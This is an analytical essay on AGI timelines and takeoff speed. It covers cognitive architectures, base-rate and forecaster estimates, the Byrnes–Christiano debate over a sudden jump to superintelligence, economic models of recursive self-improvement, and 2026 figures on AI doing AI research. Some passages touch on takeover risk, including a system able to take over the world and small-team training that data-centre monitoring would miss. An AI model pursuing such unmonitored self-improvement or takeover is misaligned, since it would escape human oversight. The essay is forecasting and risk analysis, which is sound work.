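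OpenCog is harder to date because the work behind it restarted several times. Goertzel founded a company called Webmind in 1997 to build a thinking machine, and it went bankrupt in 2001. Novamente followed, and in 2008 he released OpenCog, an open-source system based partly on Novamente's code. Hyperon, a later redesign, replaced much of OpenCog. Over nearly thirty years, these projects have controlled virtual dogs, analysed genetic data and supplied parts of the software for Sophia, a talking robot. None of them has shown the broad competence that Goertzel expects when all the parts work together, though no version has been developed continuously for that whole period.

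Money has not always been as scarce as Goertzel's conditions might suggest. SingularityNET, a company he leads, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens in 2017. Much of its work concerned a marketplace for AI services, so this was not a full test of what OpenCog could do with that much money.

Three or four projects could have been unlucky. Kotseruba and Tsotsos covered far more of the field in *40 Years of Cognitive Architectures* (2020). They estimated that researchers had created several hundred architectures. They examined 84, of which 49 were still in active development, and catalogued more than 900 practical projects that used them, in areas such as robotics, psychological modelling and game playing.

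Those numbers are evidence that the field is productive and that many people have tried this approach. Researchers have combined memory, attention, planning and learning in dozens of ways, drawing on fields from neuroscience to psychoanalysis, and none of the combinations has been enough to produce general intelligence. These are not 84 independent failures, though, because many architectures share ideas and most of their builders had narrower aims, such as explaining how people make mistakes. The survey also shows that the architectures are hard to compare because their builders rarely test them on the same tasks, so a good design could go unnoticed for some time.

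### What seventy years without success implies

Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession gives an estimate of the chance of AGI based only on the age of AI research. Under this rule, if n attempts have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Researchers usually date the field from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as one failed attempt, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72.

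The chance that failure continues for ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74, and so on up to 80/81, which cancels to 71/81. The chance of at least one success in that time is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. For the next two years, Voss's preferred period, it is 2/73, or under 3%. The rule gives even odds of success within the next 71 years.

The 12% could be much too low. The rule counts a year of research in 2026 the same as one in 1956, although there are now many more researchers, far more money and computing power, and AI systems that help with the research. If success depended on effort rather than time, and the next ten years contained as much effort as the previous seventy, the rule would give 70/141, or about 50%. The rule also leaves out how capable current systems are, and some people would say the run of failures has already ended.

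The estimate could also be too high, because Laplace's rule starts with an unreasonably high chance of success, 1 in 2 before the first attempt. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within a year and a 70/71 chance of arriving by now.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to fix the rule by choosing a lower starting chance, based on how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded. His central case used about 1 in 300 for the first year. The formula is otherwise the same, and it gives a chance of 10/379, or less than 3%, for the next ten years. He called the method "semi-informative" because it uses facts like these success rates but deliberately ignores detailed evidence about how close researchers are.

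Davidson then counted attempts in other ways, treating each 1% increase in the total research done so far, or in the computing power used to develop an AI system, as one trial. A decade of rapid growth then contains many more trials than a decade of slow growth. Taking these versions together, he arrived at a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036, with other plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%. His *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, published by Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The report came out in 2021, before ChatGPT, and a forecaster today should move a long way from its estimate because of what has happened since.

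But these are all estimates for AGI by any method. The claim that a small team could build it from ideas about the mind is narrower, so its probability must be lower. Someone who accepted the 12% and thought that a quarter of the possible routes to AGI went through such a team would give the claim 3%. The growth in effort also raises its chance less, since most of the new money pays for chips and training large models. A higher estimate would need a specific design to justify it.

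### How fast one idea can spread

The transformer is the best evidence that progress could be quick. Google's researchers published the design in a short paper in June 2017. Just under three years later, in May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which could do many language tasks from a few examples in its input. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than five and a half years after the original paper. By then the transformer had changed the whole industry, in about half the time that Cyc's founders had allowed for their plan.

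This is a good answer to anyone who cites Cyc and Soar as evidence that progress in AI has to take decades. It also shows that a long run of failures is weak evidence of how fast progress will be once somebody finds an idea that works. For example, a base rate calculated in 2016 from the history of chatbots would have been a poor predictor of what chatbots could do in 2022.

Yet these years are counted from publication, so they leave out the time people spent looking for the idea. A small team with an unfinished theory still has that search ahead of it. The transformer also depended on older work, some of it decades old. Counting only from the discovery of the right approach would leave out every year spent on Cyc, because the project never found one.

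The progress between 2017 and 2020 also required a great deal of money. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, had 117 million adjustable numbers, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Anyone could use the published design, but only organisations that could afford the training could test it at that size. A better idea about the mind might spread just as fast, but if it also needed a great deal of training to show its value, the small team that discovered it would probably not be the one to build general intelligence with it.

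### Current forecasts

Several current forecasts have much shorter timelines than any base rate suggests, and people sometimes cite them to support the claim, but interpreting them requires knowing how each one defines general intelligence.

In July 2026, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on language and school mathematics tests, and learn an old video game. To count as general, it must also pass a long, adversarial Turing test, write programs, and assemble a model car from instructions. A system might meet either definition without being able to do most people's jobs.

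The Forecasting Research Institute uses a far higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), where AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The typical expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events.

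If there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and the median arrival date is 2050 on the condition that it arrives by then, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. This figure is approximate because medians from different people don't combine exactly. However, the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading AI company during 2027 and then speeds up the company's research. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR reported a horizon of 16 hours for a model it tested in March 2026. At the estimated rate, seven doublings would bring the horizon to about 2,000 hours,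 or a working year, in the second half of 2028. This calculation simply extends the trend, and growth could slow at any point.

The dates range from 2028 to after 2050 partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Someone could, without contradiction, expect a system to meet Metaculus's first definition in 2028 and the institute's in 2045. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether current methods will keep improving at their present rate.

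None of these forecasts is about a small team with a theory of the mind. The AI Futures Project gives the most explicit reasoning, which relies on large trained models continuing to improve. *AI 2027* includes new ideas, such as a better form of memory, but thousands of AI workers at a very large company find them. The questions from Metaculus and the institute don't specify a method. Metaculus's forecast date for a general system moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2023, as language models improved, so its forecasters seem to have been reacting to the results of training.

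These forecasts therefore don't support the claim. If large-scale training produces AGI in 2030, the people who expected it to come from a short list of principles will have been wrong about how it would be built, even if their date was close. If training stops improving, new ideas will matter more, but the main reason for the short forecasts will be gone. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that training will keep improving.

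## Whether general intelligence built this way would arrive suddenly

Byrnes expects a long wait for AGI, then at most two years between a system that looks irrelevant and one far beyond human ability. Anyone who agrees needs a reason why so little work would remain at the end. In its fullest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Only a few ideas are missing, so a single discovery could complete the set.
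2. The world already has enough computing power to run the result.
3. The last idea works without long tuning.
4. The finished system improves itself and so goes far beyond human ability.

If any one of these conditions doesn't hold, people would probably get more time. If many ideas are missing, each discovery gives some warning of the next. If the system needs more chips than exist, its builders have to wait for new factories and power stations. A system that needed long tuning might stay mediocre for years, as the first aeroplanes did. One that couldn't improve itself might stop near the human level, at least until its builders ran it faster or in more copies.

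The argument also gets weaker with each premise it depends on. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, all four together have about a 24% chance. Dropping the premise about self-improvement raises this to about 34%. The best-known defenders of a fast takeoff rely on different premises.

| Premise | Yudkowsky | Leahy | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few ideas are missing | Helps his case | Doesn't need it | Relies on it |
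| Enough computing power exists | Relies on it | Assumes large companies supply it | Relies on it |
| The last idea needs little tuning | Doesn't need it if the system can tune itself | Relies on it in part | Relies on it |
| The system improves itself | Relies on it | Relies on it | Doesn't need it |

### Yudkowsky and Leahy on self-improvement

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. According to Byrnes in *Foom & Doom 1*, Yudkowsky considers human brains very inefficient and human institutions even more so. He therefore expects that an AI would become much better than people at AI research and then rapidly improve itself. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* lists the brain's inefficiency first among Yudkowsky's assumptions and calls his whole model "substantially incorrect".

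Machines could probably go well beyond human intelligence, even if the brain makes excellent use of its energy and materials. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024), in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, points out that nerve signals travel at no more than 200 metres a second, and that people can keep only about four to seven items in mind when they reason step by step. Byrnes adds that engineers could give a brain-like system more neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies learn. These advantages don't establish how quickly a system could surpass people.

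Leahy explained his own view in December 2022, in a written conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He expected sharp gains from systems like the language models of the time, so he didn't need a theory of the mind. He thought some methods of self-improvement require a certain level of intelligence. For example, people can examine and correct their own reasoning, but chimpanzees can't. An AI that crossed such a threshold would improve quickly until something else held it back, and Leahy expected it to cross several.

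His evidence was that people went from farming to spaceflight in about ten thousand years. He attributes humanity's rise to larger brains, language and culture, and better methods of thinking, and he expects AI to have all of these to a greater degree. But human brains changed very little over that period, so most of the gain must have come from accumulated culture, which Hanson would count as evidence for his own side.

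### Thirty person-years and one graphics card

Byrnes gives the most specific estimates. Once the new kind of AI does anything people recognise as a step towards AGI, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and development. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He contrasts this with the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the same progress takes millions of person-years.

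He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. That would be less than a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using to train language models in 2022. He expects a training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks, and he doesn't rule out that the method could go from looking relevant to reaching superintelligence within the same week of a single run.

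If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups could train such a system once they knew how, and governments that monitor large data centres would see very little of this training. Byrnes uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that can learn a subject very quickly, even if it doesn't already know everything. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency on Monday and understand it better than any human expert after a day of study.

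Byrnes expects so little work at the end mainly because a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes thinks a method that can discover what humans know could also discover what they don't. This is plausible, but unlike AlphaZero, a brain-like system would presumably also learn from books and teachers, which can't teach it what humans don't yet know.

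Byrnes also expects that once people understand in outline how the brain works things out, they will be able to consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers for the remaining details whenever they get stuck. He rejects the long history of small improvements to language models as a guide, because he thinks those improvements came largely from the models' dependence on data and computing power. These arguments don't lead specifically to his figure of 30 person-years, which he presents as a guess. Someone who accepted his whole account of the cortex could reasonably guess 3,000.

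Self-improvement plays only a small part in his account. He argues that by the time an AI can do excellent AI research, it will already have a general ability to work things out and the decisive step will be over, so its research would only shorten a transition that was already short.

### Whether a weaker version comes first

The main reply is Christiano's argument, in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world in a year, somebody will probably build a worse one that is already extremely useful. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines slow takeoff as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate, so a "slow" takeoff would still feel extraordinary.

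Christiano's argument is particularly strong against Byrnes's figures for computing power. Suppose the finished algorithm needs one graphics card. A version a thousand times less efficient would need a thousand cards, and large AI companies already have many times that number. A company could therefore reach human-level AI with the less efficient version before anyone managed it on one card in a basement, and everyone else would have some warning during the years spent improving its efficiency.

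Byrnes answers that a slow takeoff requires a bottleneck that leaves the new method impressive enough to look like a path to AGI, yet keeps it short of superintelligence for hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of anything that would do this. Inefficiency seems likely to do it only if someone spends heavily on the method while it is still inefficient. Byrnes expects early versions to do less than language models, so a company might see no reason to give them thousands of chips.

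The disagreement also depends on how well an unfinished algorithm works. niplav observes that in ordinary programming, an algorithm that is 99% complete doesn't give even 1% of the benefit, because it doesn't work. A network with a poor learning rule usually still learns, only more slowly or less well. A single missing part can still matter a great deal in a learning system, as memory did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, although models without the extra memory had already been improving for months.

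The brain evolved through useful stages, which supports Christiano to some extent, but an engineer copying the finished brain might skip those stages. Someone who copied a modern car one part at a time could have most of a car and still be unable to drive it. Whether this happens depends on the order in which people work out the parts, and nobody can predict that order.

AI Impacts, the group that interviewed Hanson about these questions, looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty technological trends. In 2020 it reported ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included nuclear weapons, for their explosive power relative to their weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which failed within weeks. A large jump in one measure therefore needn't transform the world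 at once. The count probably makes jumps look more common than they are, because the researchers chose some trends expecting to find jumps in them.

In separate work for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo applied a general form of Christiano's test to world output, looking for periods in which it doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The three centuries after 1300 come close, since output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years immediately before. But output had fallen between 1100 and 1300 after an earlier doubling, so part of the later growth was recovery.

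The essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic output for this purpose at all. Businesses can take years to adopt a new technology, so AI might become extremely capable before it had much effect on growth. The economy would then fail Christiano's test even though weaker systems had come first, and people watching AI itself would have had a warning that did not appear in the economic statistics.

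Shah put a similar argument to Leahy in terms of behaviour. He expected at least a year between AI systems that pursue goals as coherently as people do and a system that could take over the world, and he considered even a one-year transition surprisingly fast. In the meantime, companies would be using the weaker systems, and trained supervisors could notice these systems becoming more coherent. Leahy was less sure there would be a year. He was willing to assume one, but didn't think it would be enough. They disagreed more about what people could accomplish in that time than about the speed of the transition.

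### A fast transition without a missing idea

In 2023 Davidson published a report for Open Philanthropy on takeoff speeds. He assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current AI, with no new paradigm. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them.

Davidson measures the distance between these points in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If human investment alone multiplies effective compute by about 3.2 each year, the transition takes eight years. With a more detailed model, in which AI speeds up research and economic growth, his best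 guess falls to about five years. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years.

Those years come before AI reaches human level in every area, so they aren't a fast takeoff in the usual sense. They would also be easy to notice, since Davidson estimates that AI at his starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The next step, from AGI to superintelligence, would be much closer to a fast takeoff. He expects it to take less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

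Davidson leaves out new paradigms, so we can't use his results to judge whether Byrnes is right. They do show that a very quick transition could happen without a new paradigm. niplav thinks even Davidson's estimates may be too slow, because Davidson assumes that AI will be at best about as efficient as the human brain.

### When software improves its own researchers

The step beyond AGI depends on whether improvements in AI software make further improvements come faster. Economists use a simple model to study this. Let S be the quality of the software, measured by how much it achieves with a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of S is

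g = a · R^m · S^(−b)

where a is a constant. The exponent m is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling the effort less than doubles progress. The exponent b measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better, since researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as S rises. But if AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m−b), and progress speeds up only if m is greater than b.

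The table shows two cases, both with m at 0.6. The values are illustrative. The times assume that the first doubling of S would take a year at the level of research effort before any sudden increase.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the growth rate each time S doubles | about +7% | about −16% |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 26 years |
| Time for ten doublings after a sudden tenfold rise in research effort | 1.9 years | 6.4 years |

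Self-improvement can therefore speed up without being sudden. In the favourable case, software has to become a thousand times better before its growth rate doubles. A sudden tenfold increase in the number of researchers makes more difference at first, because it multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.6, or about four. With that increase, even in the unfavourable case, software would double three times in the first eleven months, before the slowdown became serious.

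Researchers often express the comparison between m and b as a ratio, r, which is 1.2 in the favourable case and 0.7 in the other. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, and Ho and Whitfill think the data behind them are poor.

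The model also assumes that research needs only AI researchers, but they need chips for experiments too. If a shortage of those chips made research effort rise only with the square root of S, R^m would rise as S^0.3, and growth would slow down in both cases.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes another way acceleration could stop. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, training would still take half as much computing power as before. Progress would seem to take off and then stall until AI could improve the other stage too.

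### What AI has contributed to AI research so far

In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research their own models do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average engineer there merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to estimate that share, so the exact figure is open to doubt.

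OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on AI agents. The median researcher was spending almost nothing on coding agents in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. The software developer Simon Willison, who reproduced a chart of this spending from an OpenAI report, guesses that a steep rise began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra (Willison 2026).

So far, AI progress as a whole has not accelerated to match. Anthropic reports no sustained doubling in its pace. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests into one score, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024. But most of the rise in AI-led research happened during 2026, so its full effect may show only in later models.

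One explanation is that agents are doing the easier research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to robots that pick the low apples and leave the high ones to people. METR tested something like this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements in the contest had made training 33 times faster, or about 4% faster each on average. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and they made only small contributions. However, METR ran this test before GPT-6 Astra was released, and few easy gains were left because people had already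 worked so hard on the contest.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is now strong enough to sustain itself. They note that the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has accompanied about 1% more efficiency. They estimate from the relation between computing power and test scores that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 points on Epoch's index. On these figures, progress accelerates by itself if each extra point increases research effort by more than about 15%.

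For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff said that Claude had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026, or roughly 9% more productive per point. At the threshold of 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the fourfold gain is an overestimate, so the true gain per point is probably even further below the threshold.

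But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points have probably been worth more than the earlier ones. The estimate of the returns to research is also out of date, because it relies on a rate of progress measured in 2024. OpenAI has since said that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing faster than algorithms are improving, the returns are lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher than 15%. Two of them, in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

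A steady trend also doesn't rule out a later acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of self-improvement feedback with the growing difficulty of research, using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development. An epidemic just above 1 grows slowly at first, and AI research could likewise pass the threshold before anyone saw an acceleration. More money and chips can also produce rapid progress without this feedback.

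### What a theory of the mind still adds

The case for a fast takeoff no longer depends on discovering a missing principle of intelligence. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) start from AI companies' use of their own models to help with research. They argue that future systems could handle the whole process, from choosing questions to testing new models, and that the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns. These systems could be trained models with ordinary software around them.

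Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that once AI can do all AI research, algorithms could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching a limit. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year in effective compute. If there is that much room for improvement, fast research could take AI a long way.

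Under both arguments, AI could go from human-level to far beyond it within months, but the arguments differ on where this would happen. Automated research requires excellent models and a great many chips to run them and test their ideas. Only a few companies have these, and outsiders can see some of their spending and many of their products. Byrnes's scenario could begin with a small group that nobody was watching. His premise therefore better explains how a takeoff could come without warning than how it could be fast.

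It also avoids some of the bottlenecks. If one last idea moves a system most of the way to superintelligence, progress doesn't depend on whether m exceeds b, because the main jump happens before self-improvement begins. A system that trains on one graphics card also wouldn't have to wait for more chips, whereas automated research on language models might. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only while computing power keeps growing, so progress stops if chip supply limits prevent further growth.

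A good theory of the mind might also supply abilities that automated research doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration will probably be limited to work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could improve greatly at such tasks and still be poor at learning an unfamiliar job. Byrnes and Sutton believe that language models lack this ability, and if they are right, faster research on the same kind of model may never provide it.

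The automated researchers might find the missing method themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve test scores could come across an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating itself during use. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever be more than helpful tools in that search, but says he would be about as worried if they did find it. In that case, the companies with the most automated researchers would probably get there before a small team.
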